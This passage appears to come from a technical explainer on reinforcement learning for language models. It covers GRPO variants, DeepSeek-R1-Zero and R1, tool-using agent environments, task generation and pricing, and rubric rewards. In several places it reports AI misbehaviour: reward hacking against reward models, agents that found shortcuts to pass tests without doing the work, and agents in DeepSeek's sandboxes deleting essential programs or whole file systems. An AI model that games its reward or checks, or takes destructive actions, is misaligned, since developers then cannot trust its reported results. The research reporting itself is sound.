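|---|---|
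| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignoring cut-off responses | 36 |
| Higher upper clip limit | 38 |
| Gradual length penalty | 41 |
| Equal weight for every token | 42 |
| Dynamic sampling | 50 |

The table credits each change with the points gained when the developers added it, and adding the changes in another order might divide the credit differently. Gains of one or two points also mean little on a test of 30 questions, although each score is an average over 32 attempts. The evidence is strongest for dynamic sampling, which came with a gain of eight points. More than a year later, *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) still used dynamic sampling as its starting point.

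### Length bias and Dr. GRPO

The factor 1/|oᵢ| in GRPO divides a rollout's advantage among its tokens. In the example above, a wrong answer of 200 tokens receives a penalty of 0.0029 per token, while one of 2,000 tokens receives 0.00029. Training therefore suppresses long wrong answers less than short ones, and it reinforces short correct answers more than long ones. Responses may shrink as the model gets more answers right, but on problems it keeps failing they can grow longer without getting better.

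Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", which divides by a constant instead of the response length. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with each method. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward began rising more slowly. Dr. GRPO kept responses shorter, especially wrong ones, with similar accuracy. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the explanation with a different comparison. Training on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone. Liu and colleagues also found the same division by length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO.

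DAPO addresses the same problem by weighting every token in the group equally, so longer responses count for more. Its developers had noticed that very long rollouts often contained gibberish and repetition, which plain GRPO barely penalised.

Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues argue that this division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. On such questions, only the rarer outcome gets a larger advantage than it would at a 50% pass rate. If one rollout in 64 succeeds, its advantage is +7.9, but each of the 63 failures gets −0.13. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, is therefore only partly right when it describes these questions as having larger advantages than those with a 50% pass rate.

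Under either method, problems with pass rates near 50% get the most total weight across the group. Without division by the standard deviation, the total weight on a problem's successes is p(1 − p), so a problem with a 50% pass rate gets about 13 times the weight of one at 2%. With the division, the weight is the square root of p(1 − p), and the ratio falls to 3.6. *DisCO* (2025) therefore objects that Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, still has a difficulty bias. Dr. GRPO follows the gradient of the average pass rate, so it suits a developer who wants to raise that average, but one who cares more about hard problems may prefer to keep the division.

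### Unstable ratios: GSPO and CISPO

Many large models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) found that in one such model, with 30 billion parameters, each update changed about 10% of the experts that processed a given rollout. This change in routing can make a token's probability jump, which makes its ratio erratic and can stop GRPO from converging. One remedy is to force the model to reuse the earlier routing, but this takes extra memory and communication between processors, and can limit the model's capacity.

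Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) instead uses one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of its T token ratios:

s = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T)^(1/T)

Three tokens with ratios of 1.5, 0.8 and 0.9 give s = 1.03, so one erratic token has little effect. GSPO clips s and applies the same factor to every token. *ACLArena* (2026) used GSPO at every stage of agent training because noise in token ratios can build up over long rollouts. The drawback, according to *HISPO* (2026), is that GSPO can't distinguish between parts of a chain of reasoning.

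The reason GSPO works is less clear. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compares training a mixture-of-experts model with and without the response-level ratio as a weight, keeping response-level clipping in both cases. The learning curves mostly overlapped. This suggests that the benefit comes from clipping whole responses, and that using the ratio to correct for out-of-date rollouts may be unnecessary. The experiment covers only one model and one set of mathematics problems.

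PPO drops a token from the update when its ratio passes the limit. CISPO, which Lambert lists as the algorithm for the Chinese model MiniMax-M1, caps the ratio instead and uses it as a fixed weight, so the token still contributes. This addresses the same problem as DAPO's higher clip limit, because rare tokens reach the limit soonest.

### Separate engines and out-of-date rollouts

Large training systems generate rollouts with one program and update the weights with another. DeepSeek's system for R1 generated rollouts with vLLM, a program built for fast text generation, and computed the updates in a separate training module. The two programs can give slightly different probabilities for the same token, even with the same weights, because they round numbers and order their calculations differently. If one gives 0.50 and the other 0.45, the ratio is 0.9 before the weights have changed.

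Small differences add up over a long response. An error of 0.1% per token, always in the same direction, changes the probability of a 1,000-token response by a factor of 2.7. Mixture-of-experts models are more vulnerable, because a tiny numerical difference can send a token to another expert. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) uses GSPO partly because routing shifts can cause a mismatch between training and generation that makes the model collapse.

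If the system updates the weights only after every rollout has finished, most processors sit idle while the longest rollouts run. Asynchronous systems avoid this by continuing to generate rollouts during training. Some rollouts then come from a policy that is several updates old, so the ratios move further from 1. Training is faster, but the developer has to rely more on clipping or discard the oldest rollouts. DeepSeek used a milder form of asynchrony for R1, running the verifiers at the same time as other work so that slow tests didn't delay it.

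### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The R1-Zero experiment made this kind of training famous. DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. The company skipped SFT because it suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model tried. It used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another.

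The reward was the sum of two equally weighted rule-based scores, one for accuracy and one for using the tags. DeepSeek did not use reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large runs. Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each. Training lasted 10,400 steps and took about 101,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000, excluding the far larger cost of the base model.

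R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. Both figures are well above the average human competitor's score. The pretraining data run to July 2024 and could have included some AIME solutions, although DeepSeek filtered out matching passages. But R1-Zero scored 88.1% on a Chinese olympiad held after that date, so memorised answers can't explain the whole result. On a standard set of competition problems, accuracy rose most at the hardest level, from about 55% to 90%.

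Responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, without any reward for length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" appeared five to seven times as often. In one solution the model stopped, wrote that it had reached an "aha moment", and went back over its steps. DeepSeek presented this as reasoning behaviour that emerged from the reward alone.

Later analysis weakened that interpretation. Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, before any reinforcement learning, and found that it already wrote "Aha" and "wait" and rechecked its work. R1-Zero did so more often, but its responses with such reflection were not necessarily more accurate. GRPO's length bias may also have contributed to the longer responses. The spike in "wait" came after step 8,000, close to step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens. DeepSeek reports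 that accuracy and length both jumped at that change.

Although DeepSeek skipped SFT, the model may also have encountered worked reasoning during pretraining. DeepSeek acknowledges that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers generated by OpenAI models. The experiment shows that a verifier and a strong base model can produce a large gain without a separate stage of training on worked examples. Whether the gain consists of new abilities is disputed.

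R1-Zero's reasoning was difficult to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, the main languages of its pretraining data. The reward did not discourage this, because the verifier scored only the answer and the tags. The model was also weak outside reasoning tasks, following all the instructions in fewer than half of the prompts on one benchmark.

### What R1 added

To fix these problems, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages. It first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable solutions. Most of the reasoning in them came from R1-Zero, then people and a language model rewrote it in a conversational style. In the second stage, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning with an extra reward for the share of words in the right language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered coding scores.

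DeepSeek then used the resulting model to generate many solutions and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks. It fine-tuned the base model again on the whole set, and also used the set to train several smaller models. DeepSeek finished with more reinforcement learning, using verifiers for reasoning and reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used the preference rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led to reward hacking.

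| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After first SFT | After first RL | After second SFT | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IF-Eval (checkable instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat responses) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

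The first SFT stage made the model much better at following instructions but lowered its AIME score by 19 points, and reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss. The later stages mainly improved chat and programming. R1 ended up only slightly ahead of R1-Zero in competition mathematics and four points behind it in graduate science, so the extra stages mainly improved usability.

Few later developers followed R1-Zero in starting reinforcement learning from a plain base model. K2-Horizon first went through mid-training, and the DeepSeek-V4 specialists first went through SFT. Skipping such preparation can cause problems on agent tasks. When ACLArena applied reinforcement learning directly to search tasks, the model made format errors and more and more of its responses hit the length limit.

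The tasks have also changed. R1 could not use tools such as search engines, and DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run. R1 solved 49.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base, but its AIME score was twice V3's.

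## Training agents in environments with tools

After R1, developers accepted slow software tests in order to train agents, because an agent has to learn from the effects of its own actions. It runs a command, reads the output and chooses the next command, sometimes for more than a hundred turns. It needs an environment in which to do this during training, and a market for building these environments has developed.

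### The parts of an environment

An environment starts in a fixed state, such as a set of files or a filled database. The model can take certain actions through tools. The software behind the tools, real or simulated, determines what each action changes and what the model sees next. A task adds a prompt and a grader, the program or model that scores the result. Barber and Denain give these examples.

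| Environment | Actions | Example of a task | What the grader does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository at a particular commit | run commands, edit files | fix a bug | runs the tests |
| Copy of a holiday-rental website | click, type, filter | find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates | checks the final answer |
| Copy of a financial data terminal | look up figures | find the five-year growth rates of several companies | compares the figures with the correct ones |
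| Copy of a spreadsheet program | select cells, use menus | make a table of revenue by region | compares the output with a reference |

A spreadsheet clone might support hundreds of tasks. A coding environment often holds just one, because preparing a repository is fairly cheap.

Developers usually keep environments separate from the program that updates the weights. For the open model in *INTELLECT-3* (2025), each environment is an installable Python module with its own reward functions, so people can write and test it without changing the training code. NVIDIA's NeMo Gym runs environments as a separate service, so the model can run on GPUs while the simulated software runs on CPUs.

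NVIDIA trained one of its open models on 21 environments and 37 datasets, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). They include competition mathematics, formal proofs, terminal use and conversations that require tools. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports a total of 1.2 million rollouts and warns that an agent trained on one type of environment tends to overfit its reward.

### One repair, from container to reward

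For the calendar bug, the system first starts a container from a saved image. The image holds an operating system, the library as it was before the repair, and the packages that library depends on. It leaves out the tests that will decide the reward and the later commits, which contain the repair.

A program called a harness, or scaffold, sends the model the bug report and a description of the tools. Whenever the model writes a tool call, the harness runs it in the container and adds the output to the text the model reads next. A rollout might go like this.

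| Turn | The model's action | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | search the code for the day-counting function | its location in `dates.py` |
| 2 | open the file | code that multiplies the years by 365 |
| 3 | run the function on the dates in the report | 365 |
| 4 | edit the function to allow for leap years | file saved |
| 5 | run the function again | 366 |
| 6 | run the tests in the repository | one failure, in a function that calls this one |
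| 7 | edit the second function | file saved |
| 8 | run the tests again | all pass |
| 9 | stop | |

The grader now adds its own test files and runs them. Suppose there are two fail-to-pass tests and 140 pass-to-pass tests. All 142 pass, so the reward is 1. If the model had stopped after turn 5, both fail-to-pass tests would have passed, but one pass-to-pass test would have failed and the reward would have been 0.

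GRPO then compares this rollout with others on the same bug. The update changes the probabilities of the model's reasoning and tool calls, but not of the tool output, which the model did not generate. Some developers also add penalties. For example, Alibaba's Qwen Team lowered the reward of rollouts that exceeded a maximum number of turns and penalised the tokens in badly formatted tool calls (*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, 2026).

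The tool-call format matters because every harness has its own. In the Qwen Team's test of five harness formats, GPT-5.2 wrote correct tool calls 84% of the time in one and 14% in another. The team also found that training on sessions from one harness had limited benefit in others. Its model scored higher on SWE-bench Verified as the training data covered more formats, even though the amount of data stayed the same. NVIDIA varied the harnesses for the same reason in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

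NVIDIA instead gave its finance agent the same tools for searching company filings in SFT, reinforcement learning and evaluation (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026). It built the environment to target the skills in a particular finance benchmark, so an agent that scores higher on that benchmark may not perform better with an analyst's own software.

### A spreadsheet clone

In a computer-use environment, the model operates software through its screen. For the revenue task, the developer fills a clone of a spreadsheet program with raw sales records. The model receives a screenshot, or a structured list of the buttons and cells on the page, and responds by clicking or typing. After each action, the clone updates and the harness sends the model the new view.

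When the model stops, the grader checks the finished table. If the reference lists the regions as North, South and West, a strict cell-by-cell comparison would reject a correct table that starts with West. A better grader would look up each region by name and compare the totals. The clone also has to be reset before the next rollout, since GRPO's comparison is fair only if all the attempts start from the same state.

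Training agents on the real product would often be impractical. Thousands of rollouts would send real messages or change real records, and some companies object to automated visitors. Amazon, for example, has blocked most AI agents from its site. But an agent trained on a clone of the product can learn the wrong behavior if the clone works differently from the original. A researcher at one laboratory told Barber and Denain that many people use AI to throw together buggy websites that are useless for training.

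### One reward for a hundred turns

While the Qwen Team trained its software specialist, the average rollout grew from 50 turns to 130, but the grader still returned only one result, at the end. Plain GRPO applies that result equally to every action in the rollout, so in a successful repair it reinforces a pointless search at turn 12 as much as the crucial edit at turn 90. Working out which actions contributed to the result is called credit assignment.

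Longer tasks need more rollouts to average out such accidents, and fewer of those rollouts succeed. If each of 100 turns carries a 1% risk of a fatal mistake, 37% of rollouts succeed. At a 5% risk, only 0.6% do, which is below the 2–3% minimum success rate that Barber and Denain's interviewees gave. In practice, an agent can undo many of its mistakes, and learning to do so is one of the main benefits of training on long tasks.

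Partial credit gives more information than a single pass or fail. In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents that search the web and write reports, and scored each response on a tree of separate criteria, so an answer that meets most of them scores higher than one that meets none. Every turn in a rollout still gets the same advantage, so training doesn't distinguish the useful turns from the rest.

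### When the context fills up

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. For DeepSeek's late-2025 model the limit was 128,000 tokens. If each turn adds 1,500 tokens of reasoning and tool output, the context is full after 85 turns.

R1 discarded earlier reasoning whenever a new message arrived. With tools, this would make the model work through the whole problem again after every tool call. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek kept the reasoning until the user sent another message, and kept the record of tool calls even after that.

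This was still not enough for long searches. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find online, more than 20% of the test cases exceeded the context limit. DeepSeek tried several remedies that took effect once the context was 80% full. Without them, the model scored 51.4. Replacing the history with a summary raised the score to up to 60.2, with rollouts averaging 364 steps. Deleting all the earlier tool calls raised it to 67.6, possibly because deletion gives the model a fresh attempt. DeepSeek found that deletion did about as well as running several independent attempts, in far fewer steps. DeepSeek applied these remedies when testing the model, so the gains didn't come from training.

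Xie and colleagues made summaries part of training. When the context is nearly full, a second model, GPT-5-mini, sorts the findings into trusted, untrusted and uncertain claims. For each uncertain claim, it suggests a page to visit or a search to repeat. The agent continues in an empty context that contains only this summary. The researchers treated the stretch between two summaries as a separate training example, and gave all the stretches from one rollout the same advantage.

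The alternative is a longer context. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that training with contexts of up to a million tokens further improved results on very long terminal tasks.

### Uneven rollouts and millions of sandboxes

Agent rollouts vary a lot in length. Suppose 15 rollouts in a group of 16 finish in ten minutes and the last takes two hours. If each uses an equal share of the hardware and training waits for all of them, 86% of the capacity is idle over the two hours.

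DeepSeek generated rollouts asynchronously for nearly all of V4.1-Flash's reinforcement learning. The system keeps a set number of rollouts in progress. It starts the next prompt once enough rollouts, from any prompts, have finished to make room for another group of them, so a slow rollout doesn't hold up the others.

Grading can be slow too. The graders for QUEST check many criteria, and took four minutes on average and up to 30 minutes. Xie and colleagues sent each finished rollout to a separate pool of graders and updated the weights whenever enough scores had come back. They also stored search results and web pages, and reused the stored results for repeated or very similarly worded searches instead of paying for new ones.

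Every coding rollout needs its own sealed-off container, or sandbox. DeepSeek says training V4.1 required millions of sandboxes at once. Its engineers raised the number that one machine could run without noticeable slowing from about 1,000 to more than 2,500, so a million sandboxes would need about 400 machines. Running many sandboxes on one machine can distort results that depend on timing, so DeepSeek gives timing-sensitive runs priority on the processor. Its agents deleted essential programs and sometimes the whole file system. DeepSeek counts the resulting crashes as failed rollouts.

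### Mining repositories and planting bugs

All this machinery needs a supply of tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 trained on about 85,000 agent tasks, of four types.

| Type | Tasks | Tools | Source of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | real | written by models |
| Software repair | 24,667 | real | taken from existing material |
| Calculation and data analysis in Python | 5,908 | real | taken from existing material |
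| General, such as trip planning | 4,417 | synthetic | written by models |

For the software tasks, DeepSeek collected millions of issue reports from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, along with the code changes that resolved them. After these were filtered, an agent installed each remaining project and ran its tests. DeepSeek accepted an environment only if the original code change made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing tests. Tens of thousands of environments met this condition, or at most a few percent of the original candidates.

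The Qwen Team mined GitHub in a similar way for Qwen3-Coder-Next. The team required a verification script that could distinguish the faulty code from the repaired code by running both. The agents that built the environments sometimes took shortcuts, so the team filtered out scripts that didn't work and trained a dedicated model to build better ones. Another agent removed tasks with ambiguous descriptions or mismatched tests.

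Real repairs with good tests are limited, but a developer can plant any number of bugs in working code. If a calendar library handles leap years correctly, a model can rewrite the function so that it doesn't, then write a bug report describing the symptom. The Qwen Team kept a planted bug only if existing tests failed with it and passed after its removal, and hid the tests that exposed it. This produced about 800,000 tasks in more than nine programming languages.

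A planted bug has a known repair and existing tests, so fixes are easy to check. It may be less realistic, though, because a model that writes both the bug and the report has information about the cause that a user reporting a real bug usually lacks.

For shorter programming tasks without tests, the Qwen Team had models write the tests and kept those on which independently generated solutions agreed most. This removes many odd tests, but if most of the solutions share a mistake, the test will enforce it.

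Qwen3-Coder-Next has 80 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. It solved 70.6% of SWE-bench Verified in the SWE-Agent harness. Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter successor to Kimi K2, solved 73.2% in the same harness. Qwen3-Coder-Next was also trained on trillions of tokens of code and other data in mid-training, including sessions recorded from a larger model, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of the planted bugs.

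### Generating tools, questions and workplaces

For general tasks, DeepSeek had an agent build the whole environment. For trip planning, the agent collects data on hotels, restaurants and attractions and stores it in a database. It writes tools to query the database, then a simple task, a program that solves it and a program that checks the solution. The solution may use only the tools, so a model with the same tools could solve the task. If the checker rejects the solution, the agent revises the solution or the checker. It then makes the task harder and repeats the process, adding tools if necessary.

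The task in the published example is to plan a three-day trip with no repeated city, hotel or restaurant, and with spending limits on the second day that depend on the price of the hotel. If each city has 10 hotels, 20 restaurants and 10 attractions, there are 38,000 ways to choose a hotel, two different restaurants and an attraction for one day. For three days in three chosen cities, there are about 55 trillion possible plans. The checker only has to look up a plan's items and test each condition.

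DeepSeek ran its model 100 times on each task and kept the tasks it solved at least once, leaving 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. This filter removes impossible tasks, but also some that are difficult but solvable. A task the model solves 1% of the time has a 63% chance of being kept, and one it solves 0.1% of the time has about a 10% chance.

On a sample of 50 of these tasks, DeepSeek's earlier model V3.2-Exp solved 12% on the first attempt. GPT-5 solved 62% on the first attempt and 82% within four, so most of the tasks are difficult but solvable. DeepSeek then trained a model on synthetic general tasks alone. It improved substantially on three tool-use benchmarks, whereas V3.2-Exp, whose reinforcement learning covered only search and code, showed no improvement. This is good evidence that skills learned with invented tools carry over to other tools, although it comes from DeepSeek's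 own tests, and V3.2-Exp may differ from the new model in other ways.

Search questions need a different process. DeepSeek had one agent start from an obscure person, place or thing, explore it online and write a question with an answer. Several other agents then tried the question, and a checking agent verified all the answers. DeepSeek kept a question only if the original answer was right and all the other attempts were wrong. This filter selects for difficulty as well as correctness. The checking agent has to be reliable, because a wrong reference answer would make every correct attempt look wrong.

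The type of question an agent trains on affects what it learns. *QUEST* compares three search agents of about 30 billion parameters. Tongyi DeepResearch, trained on questions with single answers, did best on three benchmarks that depend on finding facts. OpenResearcher did best on an offline benchmark that closely matched its training data. The QUEST agent, trained on both factual tasks and reports, did best on the other four. For a larger QUEST model, Xie and colleagues generated about 8,000 tasks and used 1,133 of them for reinforcement learning, which greatly improved the model's reports but slightly lowered its scores on two benchmarks that require expert reasoning.

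Developers are also simulating whole workplaces. One founder told Barber and Denain that coding environments were moving beyond a single repository to include a code editor, GitHub and the task tracker Linear. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek asked employees and outside partners to use its model in their normal work and voluntarily share the records. It then built imitations of the office and business software in those records, including the format of each request and response. When the model had failed at a job, DeepSeek could recreate the situation and train the model on it.

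Some tasks also need a customer or colleague, whom a language model can play. When DeepSeek tested V3.2 on customer service, V3.2 also played the customers. Simulating people this way makes long conversations cheap to run, but the agent can fail because the simulated customer gave it the wrong information.

### Matching tasks to the model

A generator can also adjust tasks to suit the model in training. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Envs-FORGE*, started with 100 terminal tasks and measured how often the current model solved each one. Their method makes an easy task harder, simplifies one that is too hard, or varies one that is already about right. It rates each possible change by the pass rate p it expects to result:

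score = exp(−(p − 0.5)² / 0.08)

The score is highest at a pass rate of 50%. If the model solves a task 90% of the time, keeping the same difficulty scores 0.14. Making the task harder while testing the same skill should lower the pass rate to 65%, which scores 0.75. The 25-point drop is a fixed assumption, and the real change may be quite different.

A model then rewrites the instructions, files, solution, tests and container together. The pipeline accepts the new environment only if the solution passes the tests. Wu and colleagues compared their method with three standard ways of prompting a model to write new tasks. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model on 100 accepted environments from each method.

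| Source of the training tasks | Attempts per accepted task | Terminal tasks (tb-core) | Terminal tasks (tb-2.0) | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 40.0% | 23.0% | 73.4% |
| Few-shot: close variants of a task | 2.26 | 43.2% | 24.1% | 74.6% |
| Self-Instruct: new tasks in the same field | 1.90 | 45.6% | 27.3% | 75.2% |
| Evol-Instruct: more complex or broader tasks | 2.07 | 46.8% | 25.6% | 75.8% |
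| Envs-FORGE | 2.91 | 49.2% | 29.4% | 77.1% |

The improvement over the base model is large for training on just 100 tasks. The simpler methods achieve most of it too, which suggests that using checked tasks matters more than choosing their exact difficulty. Envs-FORGE beats the best alternative by only 1.3 to 2.4 points, and its generator used 14–27% more tokens than the others. None of the models trained on the original 100 tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how much the rewriting added.

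Tasks for agents can now be generated very cheaply. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) describes a pipeline that started with 136 existing environments and produced 105 accepted terminal tasks, a 77% acceptance rate, for about $1.08 each. The tasks had a median depth of 45 turns, compared with 5 to 9 in existing synthetic collections. The $1.08 excludes the cost of building the original environments, testing the tasks, and measuring their depth.

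### What laboratories pay

Tasks made by people cost far more. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 per task, with rare quotes of $20,000 for complex software engineering. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the price of a website copy at about $20,000. One interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack, a workplace messaging program. If that copy supports 300 tasks, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each.

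Contracts for training environments often reach six or seven figures per quarter. An exclusive environment costs four to five times as much as one that the vendor can also sell to others. Vendors include new companies that specialise in environments and older data suppliers such as Mercor, Surge AI and Turing, which can quickly hire people to write tasks. Laboratories also build environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret.

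The news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Its actual spending isn't public. Even a billion dollars would be small compared with the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

The same imbalance exists for a single task. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task. The full cost of a usable task is then

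(price + $2,400) / share of tasks that work

If 70% of a vendor's tasks work and each costs $500, a usable task costs about $4,140, including computing. If 95% work and each costs $1,500, a usable task costs about $4,110. The buyer could pay three times the price for the more reliable tasks and still spend slightly less per usable task. This assumes that a broken task uses as much computing as a good one, though a developer can avoid some of that computing by testing tasks first.

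### Sales to Chinese laboratories

In November 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, reported that American companies were selling roughly $500 million worth of data to Chinese AI laboratories. That total includes an unspecified amount for environments. ChinaTalk identified at least nine sellers, partly from documents and an anonymous source. It reported that Mercor sold software engineering environments to Alibaba and, citing SemiAnalysis and Forbes, that Surge AI made sales to Tencent, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2. One vendor, AfterQuery, reportedly gets half of its $100 million annual revenue from Chinese business.

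Once a vendor has built an environment, selling another copy costs almost nothing. The environment also loses value as models improve, so the vendor gains by selling it widely and soon. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese laboratories save computing time by buying environments that American laboratories have already tested, and that this may matter more than copying the outputs of American models. It cites an estimate that rollouts take more than 70% of the time in reinforcement learning.

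The estimate shows how much a bad environment could waste, but it doesn't measure how much a buyer would save with a tested one. The buyer still has to run its own rollouts, and an environment that suited an American model may be too easy or too hard for the buyer's model. DeepSeek and the Qwen Team can also generate many tasks themselves, so a tested product would mainly give them the knowledge that it works and access to the experts who helped design it.

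### Why quality control is the bottleneck

Barber and Denain's interviewees said that experts are fairly easy to find, but that managing them and checking their work is harder as the number of tasks grows. Contractors may have a language model write the tasks they were hired to write. One founder said the company could earn more if it produced tasks faster at the required standard. Vendors have a reason to stress quality, since it justifies their prices, but researchers at laboratories that buy environments made the same complaint.

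Automatically generated tasks can still have unreliable tests. Most of these pipelines accept a task if one known solution passes its tests. This check catches broken containers and missing packages, but it doesn't show that other correct solutions would pass or that wrong ones would fail. The pylint task in SWE-bench Verified, whose tests required an unstated function name, would have passed the check because the original repair used that name. Many R2E-Gym tasks had the opposite problem, with tests that accepted wrong solutions.

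Some faults in a training task can be found only by having agents attempt it. In DeepSeek's pipeline for V4.1-Flash, one agent designs a coding task and another builds the container, tests it and removes anything that would give away the solution. Several different agents then attempt the task. An inspector checks their attempts for factual errors, tests that don't match the description and ways to pass without doing the work. If it finds a problem, a repair agent changes the task and the checks begin again. The inspector is also a model, so it may miss the same errors as the models that wrote the task.

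A check before training can also become outdated. The Qwen Team removed the obvious ways to reach the original repairs from its environments, but its agent found new ones as it improved. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that a grader usually needs many rounds of revision before it is robust. Each round requires new attempts by a capable model and a person or automated reviewer to read them, so the work grows with the number of tasks, even when writing a task costs a dollar.

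## Rewards for work that has no exact check

A program can run tests or compare two numbers, but it can't check whether an essay's argument holds together. Essays and designs have many good versions, so there is no single reference to compare them with. Medical advice has to be accurate, complete and safe, and a response can be one of these without the others. A problem that asks for a proof in ordinary mathematical prose already states the conclusion, so a correct last line is no evidence that the steps are valid.

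The older solution is a reward model trained on human preferences. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such models need many human comparisons and tend to overfit superficial features such as length and formatting. DeepSeek also limited preference rewards when it trained R1 because of reward hacking. Newer methods still rely on a model's judgment, but give the model a narrower question to answer.

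### Scoring a response against a rubric

To turn a rubric into a reward, developers give each criterion a weight w. A judge model decides whether the response meets each one (c = 1) or not (c = 0), and the reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

reward = Σ(w × c) / Σw

With a single criterion, such as "the answer is 77", this is the same as an ordinary verifier's reward.

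Experts can write the criteria, but this is slow. Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, guided by reference answers. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria each. The models labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively.

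One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. A formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) for a full correction, but the reference answer recommends about 150 mEq at first, because correcting too quickly can be harmful. The table applies three of the criteria to invented responses.

| Response | Recommends about 150 mEq (1.0) | Explains why the correction is partial (0.7) | Notes that the acidosis is severe (0.3) | Reward |
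|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | 1.7 / 2.0 = 0.85 |
| B | yes | no | yes | 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65 |
| C, which recommends 780 mEq | no | no | yes | 0.3 / 2.0 = 0.15 |

The average reward is 0.55, so GRPO reinforces A and B and suppresses C. A check on the dose alone would not distinguish A from B. But a weighted sum also gives partial credit to bad advice. If every response in a group recommended 780 mEq, the update would reinforce those that mentioned the severity.

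The alternative is to show the judge the whole rubric, ask for one rating from 1 to 10, and let the judge decide how much each criterion counts. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results this way, though adding up separate scores for each criterion makes it easier to see why a response got its total.

A rubric can also contain mistakes. For a question about the solubility of boric acid, the reference answer is one sentence, but the rubric has seven criteria. One of them rewards an explanation of "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers" that the model copied from the question.

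### What the comparisons found

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with physician-written criteria. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards. They then tested the model on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts.

| What the judge used, besides the prompt and response | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
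| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone adds 7.8 points, a rubric alone adds 8.1, and a rubric based on a reference adds 12.0, so expert knowledge and explicit criteria both help. Gunjal and colleagues call the weakest rubric method significantly better than scoring against a reference answer, but it leads by only 0.3 points.

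GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench test, so part of the gain may come from learning to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is a better check. After training on the larger question sets, the best rubric method beat unaided judging by up to 7% in relative terms on GPQA-Diamond, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

The exact weights seem to matter little. A version without the importance labels scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubrics. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Rubrics helped small judges most, raising the trained model's score by 4.7 points when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

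Later work combines rubrics with exact checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which verifiable rewards for closed problems and rubric rewards for open ones worked better together than either did alone. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls reinforcement learning with verifiable or rubric-graded rewards a standard stage of post-training. It also notes that most published recipes mix many datasets, which makes it hard to tell what each one contributes.

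### DeepSeek-V4 as its own judge

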